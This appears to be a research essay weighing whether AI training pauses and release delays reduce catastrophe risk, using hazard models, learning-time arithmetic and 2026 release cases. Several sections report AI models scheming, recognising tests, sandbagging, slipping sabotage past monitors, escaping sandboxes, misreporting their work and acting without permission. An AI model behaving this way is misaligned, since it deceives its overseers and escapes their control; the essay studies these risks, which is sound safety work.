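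The table shows the effect of a fourfold speed-up. The last column is based on an assumed 10% chance of catastrophe when crossing the range at normal speed. A total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so the probability rises a little less than the hazard.

| a | Monthly hazard | Time taken | Total hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | A quarter | A quarter | 2.6% |
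| 1 | 4× | A quarter | Unchanged | 10% |
| 1.5 | 8× | A quarter | 2× | 19% |
| 2 | 16× | A quarter | 4× | 34% |

At a = 0, the danger comes from having models of a given strength in use. Each month, someone might use one to build a weapon, or a model might escape its developer's control. If catch-up is four times as fast, models of that strength are in use for a quarter of the time. At a = 1, each new model adds a fixed risk, so ten new models carry the same total risk whether a developer introduces them over a year or over three months.

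If a is above 1, each step is more dangerous when it is taken faster. Suppose a developer produces models four times as fast, so testers have a quarter of the usual time for each one. If that makes them four times as likely to miss a fatal flaw, the monthly hazard rises 16-fold and a is 2. If it only doubles their chance of missing the flaw, the hazard rises 8-fold and a is 1.5.

The exponent *a* therefore depends partly on what developers choose to do. A developer keeps it close to 1 by giving every model the same tests and the same number of weeks of review, however many chips are available, and raises it by cutting reviews short to beat a rival.

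Catch-up also speeds up only part of a developer's progress. A developer that makes up six months of delay in three months covers nine months' worth of progress in that time, three times the normal speed. At a = 2, this triples the total hazard over those nine months' worth of progress. If the dangerous capability levels lie beyond that stretch, the developer reaches them at normal speed.

Hazard probably has several parts with different exponents. For example, over a stretch of progress at normal speed, a part with a = 0 might contribute four units of hazard and a part with a = 2 might contribute one, for a total of five. At double speed, each part would contribute two units, for a total of four. At four times normal speed, they would contribute one and four, and the total would be five again. In this example, a rebound would be safer than ordinary progress if it stayed below four times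 normal speed, and more dangerous if it went above that.

### Growth and catastrophe

Economists have studied the same problem for technology in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a model in which hazard depends only on the current level of technology (a = 0). In this model, faster progress shortens the time spent at each risky level, and a sudden jump removes the risk from the levels it skips. Both raise the chance of long-term survival, as long as hazard would eventually fall fast enough to make survival possible.

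Applied literally to AI, the model would suggest that the safest course is to leap instantly past the dangerous stage. But this result holds only if everything that affects safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology grows. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, where t is time, and hazard is the level of technology multiplied by (1 + t)^(−2). If k is 0.5, total hazard over all future time is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology grows faster, with k at 1.5, total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

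This counterexample is close to what people fear from an overhang, but it also shows how a pause could help. Some safety measures improve as time passes, even while developers wait. They therefore offer better protection against a rapid rise in capabilities that begins in two years than against an equally rapid one that begins today.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider risk that comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. If the danger of each experiment doesn't depend on how many others are under way, a faster schedule leaves the total risk unchanged. In a revised version (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high.

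The revised version also contains the exception that matters for overhang, in a passage that the business writer Web Smith quotes in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Faster growth raises this kind of risk if hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that each increase in speed adds more hazard than the one before. The safest growth rate may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses some danger. Smith concludes that pausing "merely increases exposure time". That conclusion fits a permanent halt with dangerous technology already in use, but it doesn't follow for a temporary pause during which people get better at safety, or for a field where haste causes accidents.

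### A pause while compute keeps growing

Gan applies this accounting to AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. He considers a laboratory moving from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, by which he means an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan treats them as judgements and notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5% to 10%.

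His formula for monthly hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where F is the capability of the best model. State hazard, h, is the monthly danger of operating that model, and it doesn't depend on speed. Step hazard, k, is the danger of each unit of capability gained, so its monthly contribution rises in proportion to speed. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both by the same percentage. The two hazards are equal when the laboratory runs at full speed, and three-quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months.

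As in Gan's study of agreements, compute doubles every six months and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A laboratory that stops for a year at the start therefore resumes with four times the compute it would have had at that level without a pause, and moves twice as fast. This advantage shrinks as the laboratory climbs, and by the top level it has about 1.8 times the compute and moves about 35% faster. The whole climb takes 11.2 months instead of 18, so the laboratory finishes 5.2 months late, a catch-up fraction of a little over half.

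To isolate the effect of speed, Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing. The year of waiting then adds 0.028 to total hazard, because the starting model is barely dangerous, and the faster climb afterwards removes 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70%. Catch-up lowers the risk here because the laboratory spends less time at the last levels, where each month is most dangerous.

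The gain disappears if the pause starts too late. A faster climb lowers the risk by about the same amount whenever the laboratory stops, but a stronger model is more dangerous to keep in use during the pause. The two effects cancel if the pause starts in month 12.8. Any later pause raises the risk, by 7.7 points if it starts in month 15. If the full-speed climb takes 36 months instead of 18, the threshold moves to month 30. Gan assumes that the current model stays in use throughout, so a developer that withdrew it during the pause could stop later without raising the risk.

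A steady slowdown, by contrast, raises the chance of catastrophe when safety research achieves nothing, because the laboratory spends longer at every level of capability, including the most dangerous ones. A rule that holds capability research to 7.7% of the laboratory's compute, instead of the usual 50%, delays the finish by a year and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. For the same reason, lifting a pause in steps is safer than lifting it all at once only if people use the extra months to reduce the danger, or if haste itself causes accidents.

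Gan's formula leaves out accidents caused by haste, because neither kind of hazard has an exponent above 1. Citing Trammell and Aschenbrenner, he acknowledges that such an exponent could reverse the result, and calls this "the overhang worry".

Suppose that step hazard rises with speed to the power a, that the full-speed climb stays as dangerous as before, and that safety research still achieves nothing. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start then adds risk if a exceeds about 1.6. This threshold depends on his even split between state hazard and step hazard. It would be lower if state hazard made up a smaller share, and would fall to 1 if there were no state hazard.

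The results change again if safety research works. In Gan's scenario, safety research at its usual level removes 8.3% of later hazard each month. Pausing for a year at the start and moving the freed chips to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if the laboratory climbs at its original pace afterwards. If the pause starts six weeks later and the laboratory then uses its extra compute to catch up, the chance is 20%. The later start may explain part of the difference, but a slower climb also gives the laboratory more time to learn. Either way, the pace matters far less than the year of safety research.

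### Time with stronger models

Even if speed didn't cause accidents directly, a fast rebound could leave researchers too little time to learn from strong models. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz explain that this time might be worth more than time before such models exist, because researchers can experiment on systems close to the ones they worry about. Like Belrose's, their argument also relies on using older models to help align newer ones.

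Hadshar and Lintz are not fully convinced by the case they set out. They accept that a slow takeoff would be even better if AGI arrived late, since people would have just as long with strong models and longer to prepare. Their case for hurrying holds only if waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely, and a growing compute overhang is one of their main reasons for thinking that it does.

A reader objected that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, but still thought hurrying could be the better bet. The reader imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, AI takes off fast whatever companies do, and hurrying lowers the chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the other, overhangs strongly affect takeoff speed, and hurrying raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. Averaged across both worlds, the chance of survival is 25% with hurrying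 and 3% without it.

The numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the assumption that patience is almost useless in the first world. If patience gave people a 50% chance there, waiting would be the better choice, at 27.5% to 25%.

In *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, RobertM accepts for the sake of argument that researchers learn more from stronger models. But people who believe this usually expect the last stretch before superintelligence to be short anyway, perhaps a couple of years. An overhang reduces researchers' learning time only if developers use it up much faster than that, within months or a year at most. RobertM doubts that developers could, because they have to do much of the work in sequence.

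RobertM considers three reasons someone might instead expect the last stretch to be slow. First, extra intelligence might bring sharply diminishing returns, but then AI wouldn't be dangerous enough for overhang to matter much. Second, extra intelligence might never produce sudden changes in what a system can accomplish, though RobertM thinks the large differences between people's achievements are evidence against this. Third, developers might align each model well enough to control how quickly capabilities increase. That would take far more international coordination than RobertM expects, but anyone counting on it would have good reason to fear an overhang.

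### When a pause adds to learning

Suppose steady progress would give researchers T months with models in the range that matters. A pause instead gives them w months with existing models, during which they learn at a fraction f of the later rate. Then they have m months while developers catch up through the same range. The pause leads to more learning if

f·w + m > T.

Suppose a two-year pause replaces the start of a two-year climb, so w and T are both 24 months, and researchers learn half as fast during the pause as they do later. The pause is then worth 12 months of later learning, so researchers gain overall only if the catch-up lasts more than 12 months. If it lasts six, they get the equivalent of 18 months of learning instead of 24. RobertM expects the climb to take as long after the pause as it would have without one. In that case m equals T, and the pause adds to learning whenever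 f is above zero.

| Months of catch-up after a 24-month pause | Learning rate during the pause needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 3 | 88% of the later rate |
| 6 | 75% |
| 12 | 50% |
| 18 | 25% |
| 24 | 0% |

Rearranging the inequality gives f > (T − m)/w, where the right-hand side is the catch-up fraction, the share of lost time that developers recover. A pause therefore adds to learning if researchers' learning rate during the pause, as a fraction of their later rate, exceeds the catch-up fraction. The earlier estimates suggest that a two-year ban on all training has a catch-up fraction of at most a third to a half. If so, researchers who learned half as fast during the ban as afterward would learn at least as much in total as they would have without it.

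Opinions about f vary widely. One reader of Hadshar and Lintz guessed that a pause trades six months now for three months later, which implies a catch-up fraction of 0.5. Another thought that, for alignment research, time during the takeoff was worth ten times as much as time before it. With f at 0.1, the catch-up after a two-year pause would have to last at least 21.6 months. Bostrom's expectation of a burst of safety progress once the dangerous system exists also suggests a low f.

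But f depends on the effort put into safety during the pause as well as on model strength. In Gan's scenario, moving all the chips used for capability research to safety makes safety research 2.16 times as fast. If every chip served customers instead, safety research would run at half its usual speed. So if model strength made no difference, f could be anything from 0.5 to 2.16, depending on how the chips were used. If safety research became three times as productive by the end of the climb, research during a pause that moved the capability chips to safety would still run at 72% of the final rate. These multipliers are based on Gan's assumptions about diminishing returns, not on measurements.

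He also tests whether a laboratory should delay a pause until it has stronger models to study. If safety research triples in productivity over the climb and half of what researchers learn early on loses its value by the end, the best time to start a one-year pause is month 9.2. Starting then cuts the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for starting immediately, so waiting gains only about three points even on assumptions that favour it. The best start is month 2.1 if early lessons fade but productivity stays constant, and the beginning of the climb if productivity triples but the lessons last.

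The inequality assumes that all months of learning are interchangeable once weighted by f. This assumption is reasonable for general methods, but less reasonable for a danger that researchers can study only at certain levels of capability.

### Skipping the models that scheme badly

Scheming is probably a danger of this kind. A model that schemes badly might contradict itself, write its plan down in its reasoning, or behave well only in tests that are easy to recognise. If such models come before ones that scheme well, researchers can catch a real schemer and learn what to look for. If a developer jumps past the range of capability where models scheme badly, the first schemer it trains may be one it can't catch.

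Suppose this detectable range covers a tenfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute usually grows about 15-fold a year, so developers would cross the range in about ten months, long enough to train and study more than one model. A two-year ban on all training might end with a 7- to 14-fold jump in effective compute. A developer whose best model was just below the range when the ban began might then skip the range in a single training run.

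The size of the jump from one model to the next matters more here than the speed of catch-up. A developer could avoid a large jump by training a model of intermediate size first, though a developer worried about rivals might not do so. A government that ended a pause could limit how much larger each new model may be than the last one researchers had examined.

The timing of the pause matters too. If it begins when the best models are already in the detectable range, researchers can study the most informative systems for the whole pause, and f may be close to 1. If it begins just below that range, researchers have no real schemers to study, so they have to train deceptive models on purpose without knowing how closely these resemble real ones. For evidence about scheming, the best time to pause is probably soon after developers catch the first clumsy schemers, provided those models are not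 yet very dangerous to keep.

This range may not exist. Belrose expects training to weaken a secret plan as it forms. If so, a jump in capability would lose little. Alternatively, models might become good at hiding their aims before they have any worth hiding. The first models to scheme would then already be skilled at it, and steady progress would give researchers no better chance of catching them than a jump would.

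### Whether lessons carry over to the next generation

Catching a model that schemes clumsily helps only if the lessons apply to later models. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, could undermine this. A test may be accurate for models that can't recognise it but useless for the next generation, which can, and scores might even improve. With a steady series of models, researchers can check whether scores rise along with signs that the models recognise the tests. After a jump in capability, they have only the results from before and after it, so they can't see where the test stopped working.

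Researchers have already had to discard assumptions when the technology changed. Hadshar and Lintz quote Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, who said that a few years earlier people had expected AGI to come from agents trained from scratch in games and simulated environments. They thought these agents would maximise simple scores and know little about human values, and that researchers would have to teach them how people think. Large language models already had much of that knowledge and lacked such fixed objectives.

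Leike thinks the change made alignment easier. Still, anyone who had spent a pause preparing for game-playing agents would have had to abandon much of that work. This is a reason to be wary of pausing before it is clear how dangerous systems will be designed. It is weaker evidence about pausing between successive versions of the same kind of model, where more of the old methods should still apply.

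Gan models this loss with a rule that knowledge fades as capability advances. In his main variation, half of it survives the full climb. Under this rule, the loss depends only on how far capability has moved, so a jump makes as much knowledge obsolete as a gradual climb to the same level. But a jump also stops researchers from replacing old lessons with new ones along the way.

The loss can make a safety plan fail. Gan considers a laboratory that must keep monthly hazard below a fixed ceiling and finish no more than a year late. It devotes all its compute to safety research for a year, then follows the normal path while putting all spare compute into safety research. If all its lessons last, the plan works as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes in his main scenario. If half of them fade, safety research must be at least 1.07 times as productive, so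 the plan fails in his main scenario.

He uses one half as an illustration and argues that regulators need to know how well safety knowledge carries over to stronger models. Researchers could estimate this roughly with existing models. They could build a detector using deceptive versions of an older model, then test it unchanged on deceptive versions of a newer one. If it caught 90% of the older models and 45% of the newer ones, half of its power would have carried over. They could repeat the test across two generations to see what a larger jump would do.

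This work needs no new frontier model, so a pause would be a good time for it. It would also help officials decide how large a step to allow when the pause ended. The results would be less reliable for natural schemers, which might hide their aims in ways no one had thought to train into a model.

### Society's time to adapt

People outside the laboratories also need time. In 17 of the 25 interviews conducted for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. They described laws and institutions lagging behind the technology.

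The learning inequality applies here too, but f varies with the task. A legislature that already knows what it wants to regulate can draft a law about as well during a pause as at any other time, so f is close to 1. But governments often act only after they have seen a problem, and Hadshar and Lintz think the most useful time to regulate is after very powerful systems are in use but before AGI. f is close to zero for learning to live with a kind of AI that nobody has yet encountered, and an abrupt public release at the end of the delay would leave people little time to learn.

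One reader doubted that society could adapt even to a slow takeoff, which would still be very fast by historical standards. If that is right, faster catch-up does less harm than it seems to, because society would not have adapted even with the extra months that slower catch-up would allow.

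## Holding back release while training continues

A developer that withholds a finished model but keeps training the next one creates no compute overhang. ChinaTalk doesn't count such a delay as slowing AI, because capabilities grow as fast as before. But the release gap widens during the delay.

### A scheming model inside its developer

Delaying release stops the public from misusing a model, but it does much less to contain a scheming model, because the developer's staff may already be using it. Even before release, such a model could try to weaken the tests meant to catch it, influence the training of its successor, or copy its own weights to an outside computer. The systems it would need to reach are on the developer's own network.

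OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model with advanced hacking skills could do severe harm. Someone might use it to attack others, or it might take unauthorised actions with no malicious user involved. OpenAI notes that the second danger applies to internal development as well as to release. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking one of OpenAI's own security tests, so delaying release would not have prevented the attack.

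Rodriguez (2026) sees the same problem with safety checks on finished models. The model already exists when the developer runs the checks, so hackers could steal it, and a capable enough model could try to escape.

Internal models also do a growing share of the work on their successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's research from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI use, though that figure was very uncertain. Staff mostly used the models as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. If one of these models were scheming, delaying its release would not interrupt its work on the next model, and fewer outsiders would be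 able to notice the scheming.

Restrictions on internal use address this danger more directly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring the model's written reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including in training. By the time of release, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation before its staff could use Astra or similar models. A developer can take these steps whether or not it delays release.

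But a scheming model could distort the safety evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it schemes, but it does mean that the monitors might miss a model that did.

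### The step the public sees

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year. A developer that holds a finished model for six months and keeps training should then have a model about 7.5 points better (15 × 6/12). That is close to the gap between OpenAI's o1 (December 2024, about 142 points) and GPT-5 (August 2025, 150 points).

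The usual step between record models is smaller, because several developers set records in turn. The average step is 2.5 points if a new record comes every two months and 5 points if one comes every four. A six-month hold therefore adds the equivalent of one and a half to three ordinary steps.

Progress made during a delay adds to the step that was already due. Suppose a developer normally releases a model every three months, each 3.75 points better than the last. If it withholds one model for six months and then releases its newest instead, its customers see a step of 11.25 points instead of 3.75. The step is smaller for people who also use rivals' models, unless a rule holds back every developer at once.

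By contrast, if every model permanently has to wait six months, the public gets nothing new for a while and then sees steps of the usual size, always 7.5 points behind the developer's best model. The large step comes only if the developer skips the models it withheld, or if the government drops the rule and the developer releases everything it has.

Even then, the developer could release the withheld models in order. If it closed the six-month gap in three months while it kept training, the public would see nine months of progress in three months. That is three times the normal speed, the same as in complete catch-up after a training pause. Complete catch-up is easy here because the models already exist.

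The steps may be larger now. METR found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the trend of 15 points a year sped up by the same factor, a six-month hold would add about 14 points, with a range of 11 to 21.

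Outsiders would have trouble predicting how much capability will jump when a held-back model is released. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump in 2026 and otherwise progressed at its old rate. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. An official who used public scores to decide how long a release could safely be delayed would therefore underestimate the jump at release.

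### What the index can show about danger

A 7.5-point step indicates how much new ability testers have to examine and how far the public has to adjust, but it doesn't measure added danger. METR cautions that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

Danger also depends on what a model tends to do with its abilities, and these tendencies can get better or worse as models become more capable. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while the more capable Astra never did. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more capable still, but OpenAI found it more deceptive than the earlier Astra.

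Anthropic saw a similar improvement in its Mythos models. It ran more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted system meant to contain the model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

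However, suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models. The fall may be due partly to better behaviour and partly to better recognition of tests. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

A single score can also obscure changes in the abilities that matter most. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity depends on whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A model might reach that threshold with a small rise in its overall score, or gain many points from mathematics and office work without getting close to it.

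### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. It gave access to Project Glasswing, a consortium whose members could use the model to find and repair flaws in their software (InfoQ, *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, 2026). Members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said it had no plans to make this model generally available, but wanted its users eventually to be able to deploy models of the same class safely (quoted in WaveSpeed, *What is Claude Mythos Preview*).

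Mythos Preview was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old. It scored 97.6% on problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, against 42.3% for Opus 4.6. A long delay before release can't explain this jump, because Anthropic was still training Mythos Preview in February. Training a much stronger model can surprise the public more than holding back an ordinary one for a few weeks.

About 150 organisations had received the preview by June. That month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone but kept Mythos restricted, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). It also withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide after a US export control order, iTnews reported in *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. A government can therefore interrupt access after a developer has decided to grant it. New versions of both models were out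 by September.

In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable, software blocks requests for high-risk hacking work and most biological research, and an older Claude model answers instead. Organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser limits. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic considers its safeguards equally strong. So the public gets most of the new abilities at once, while Anthropic can widen access to the dangerous ones gradually.

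METR's study gives a rare view of the release gap behind these announcements. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Zvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the released Mythos is a variant of Model 3, whose training ended in August or September. Anthropic had also finished Model 4 by then but kept it internal. Zvi considers the released and internal models reasonably close in capability. But an early version of Model 3 was better at AI research than the released version, so a gap can remain even when a company releases the "same" model.

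### GPT-6 Astra and the version OpenAI shelved

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It confirmed on 1 September that the model had, and began releasing it on 3 September. Vetted organisations got access first, followed over the next few days by paying ChatGPT users and software developers. OpenAI gave a small group of testers the advanced hacking abilities and planned to extend these to more defenders later. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered release frustrated users and that Altman apologised for it.

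Restricting an ability inside a public model is a weaker safeguard than withholding the model, because users can keep probing the restrictions. When OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests. If every attempt were independent, someone who tried five times would have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^5). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including closer monitoring of suspicious accounts.

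On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) attributes the decision to the company's safety standards. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing demanding tasks without help. But according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, it was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe.

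Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily. OpenAI shelved the product but retained the capability, since it reportedly kept the base model, the version that exists before the later stages of training, and planned to train it further.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Bloomberg reports in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It was the first released OpenAI model to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitors in some of them.

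The omissions resemble one of the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have reduced the problem enough to meet its standard, but outsiders can't compare the two models because OpenAI never released Astra. The delay gave OpenAI time to work on the faults, and the model that followed was also harder to test in some respects.

All three holds were much shorter than six months. The table applies the trend of 15 points a year to each hold to show how much progress the time alone would account for. The figures are not the models' scores.

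| Model | Start of the hold | What the public received | Length | Progress on trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, in June | About 2 months | 2.5 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September | 27 days | 1.1 points |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November | 50 days | 2.1 points |

Holds of this length add at most about one ordinary step in capability, or two if progress really has become 1.9 times as fast, so they offer little evidence about how people would cope with the jump after a much longer hold.

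### What a hold gives defenders and researchers

The strongest practical case for withholding Mythos Preview was that it gave software makers time to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used successive Claude models for this throughout 2026. Its engineer Brian Grinstead reports that each round left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results on Mozilla's measures of bug-finding.

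This supports giving defenders early access, but it also shows that early access to one model isn't enough. Each stronger model finds flaws the last one missed, so defenders need early access to each new one. The advantage lasts only until attackers can use a comparable model from another developer, and it helps only where software makers write fixes and users install them. A consortium of large companies may also leave out small software projects that many others depend on.

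A hold also gives researchers time to examine the finished model, and this may be its main benefit in dealing with scheming. They can look for hidden aims in the model's internal computations and try to make it misbehave, without having to finish before a launch date. But the developer keeps training during the hold. If a study takes four months and the developer finishes a stronger model every two, the results will describe a model two generations old. This is a problem unless the lessons carry over to newer models or the developer slows down.

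### Which benefits need wide release

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts distinguishes two benefits of AI progress that a release delay affects differently. Stronger models can help safety research, and experience with them can help society prepare for still stronger ones. He thinks developers could provide most of the research benefit by sharing models with safety researchers. He thinks the benefit to society probably requires wide use, although alarming demonstrations could provide part of it.

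The 2026 cases suggest a finer division:

| Benefit | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Research on scheming | Safety researchers who can study the model's weights and full reasoning |
| Independent checks on the developer's claims | Outside testers who are free to publish |
| Repair of vulnerable software | Vetted security teams, including those of small projects |
| Discovery of rare faults in ordinary use | Very large numbers of varied users |
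| Adaptation of work, education and law | The public |

Operating experience is hard to replace because tests can miss rare faults. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor on more than 54,000 tasks taken from internal use of its coding tool. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has only a 42% chance of appearing at least once in 54,000. At a million tasks a day, it would appear about ten times daily. Public users also make requests that a company's own engineers would never think of.

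Wide release may not expose a scheming model, because the model could behave perfectly through millions of ordinary tasks while it waits for a good opportunity. Wide release could expose a careless schemer, but so could close monitoring of the model's work inside the company, where it has access to more valuable systems. Giving a few researchers deeper access is therefore probably more useful for detecting scheming than giving millions of people shallow access.

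Society's need to adapt is the better argument for release. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it published a 244-page account of the model, its first for a model it wasn't selling. That account is close to the demonstrations Stein-Perlman has in mind. It could warn banks and governments about hacking, but it couldn't show accountants or teachers how the model would change their work.

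Most people may lose little from a hold of a few months, because they don't yet use much of what existing models can do. They lose more if the hold lasts for years, or if the withheld model can do something quite new. Staged access reduces the loss without giving everyone the most dangerous abilities at once. Fable and Mythos are an example, although the arrangement depends on safeguards that users can't easily get around.

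Developers can give researchers access as an alternative to wide release, but they don't always do so. Kelly (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that Anthropic had left the UK AI Security Institute out of testing before release for the first time. The institute, METR and another outside group did test the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November.

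Access also doesn't guarantee that the public will learn what researchers find. METR had unusually detailed access to Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published report. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, but the removals leave readers to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

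Giving testers access to a model also doesn't mean that their results will affect the decision to release it. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

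## How overhang changes the value of waiting

The overhang argument's fifth premise is that a delay adds more danger than it removes. Testing this premise requires estimating how much the evidence gained during a delay is worth and how much extra danger would cancel out that benefit.

### Quasi-option value

Economists first studied this kind of problem in decisions about wilderness. Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming or preserve it. It knows roughly what the crops would earn, but not what the forest is worth, since the forest may contain plants with valuable genes. The government can preserve the forest now and still clear it later, but it can't undo the clearing.

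Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and, separately, Henry (1974) showed that a government that expects to learn more should be slower to clear a forest than one that ignores what it might learn. The option value of waiting when a decision is irreversible is called quasi-option value.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a cost-benefit analysis manual, measures quasi-option value as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment. In the chapter's example, a government that waits gets 320 if it then preserves a valuable forest, 60 if it preserves a poor one and 140 if it clears the land. If the forest is equally likely to be valuable or poor, waiting to find out before choosing is worth 230, while preserving the forest for good is worth 190. If clearing it at once were worth 200, the quasi-option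 value would be 30.

The calculation only compares averages, so this value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that the value Arrow, Fisher and Henry described can't exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole. Hanemann also found that some results change when the choice isn't all or nothing, as with a staged release.

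Deploying a scheming system could be as irreversible as clearing a forest, since a developer can withdraw a model that gives bad answers but may be unable to recover one that has copied itself elsewhere. But a forest stays the same while a government decides what to do with it. The OECD chapter contrasts this with climate policy, where warming and its damage increase during the wait. Waiting may therefore allow irreversible warming, although acting early may waste money that can't be recovered.

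Overhang makes AI more like the climate case. It can make later deployment more dangerous because developers reach the deployed system in a larger or faster step. It can also leave developers with outdated evidence if they test one system during the delay and deploy a stronger one afterwards.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a system that might be scheming. The numbers here are invented. Deploying a safe system is worth 100 now, or 90 after a year. Deploying a schemer is worth −900, and not deploying is worth 0. If the developer waits a year, it can use a test that catches 60% of schemers but wrongly fails 10% of safe systems.

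If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the system is scheming, deploying now is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50.

If it waits and deploys only after a pass, there are three possible results:

- The system is safe and passes, with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%. The developer gains 90.
- The system is scheming and passes, with probability 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. The developer loses 900.
- The system fails, with probability 12.5%. The developer shelves it and gets nothing.

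Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.855 × 90 − 0.02 × 900 = 58.95, which is 8.95 more than deploying now. Waiting a year and learning nothing would have an expected value of 40.5. So the information adds 18.45 to the expected value, and the year's delay subtracts 9.5.

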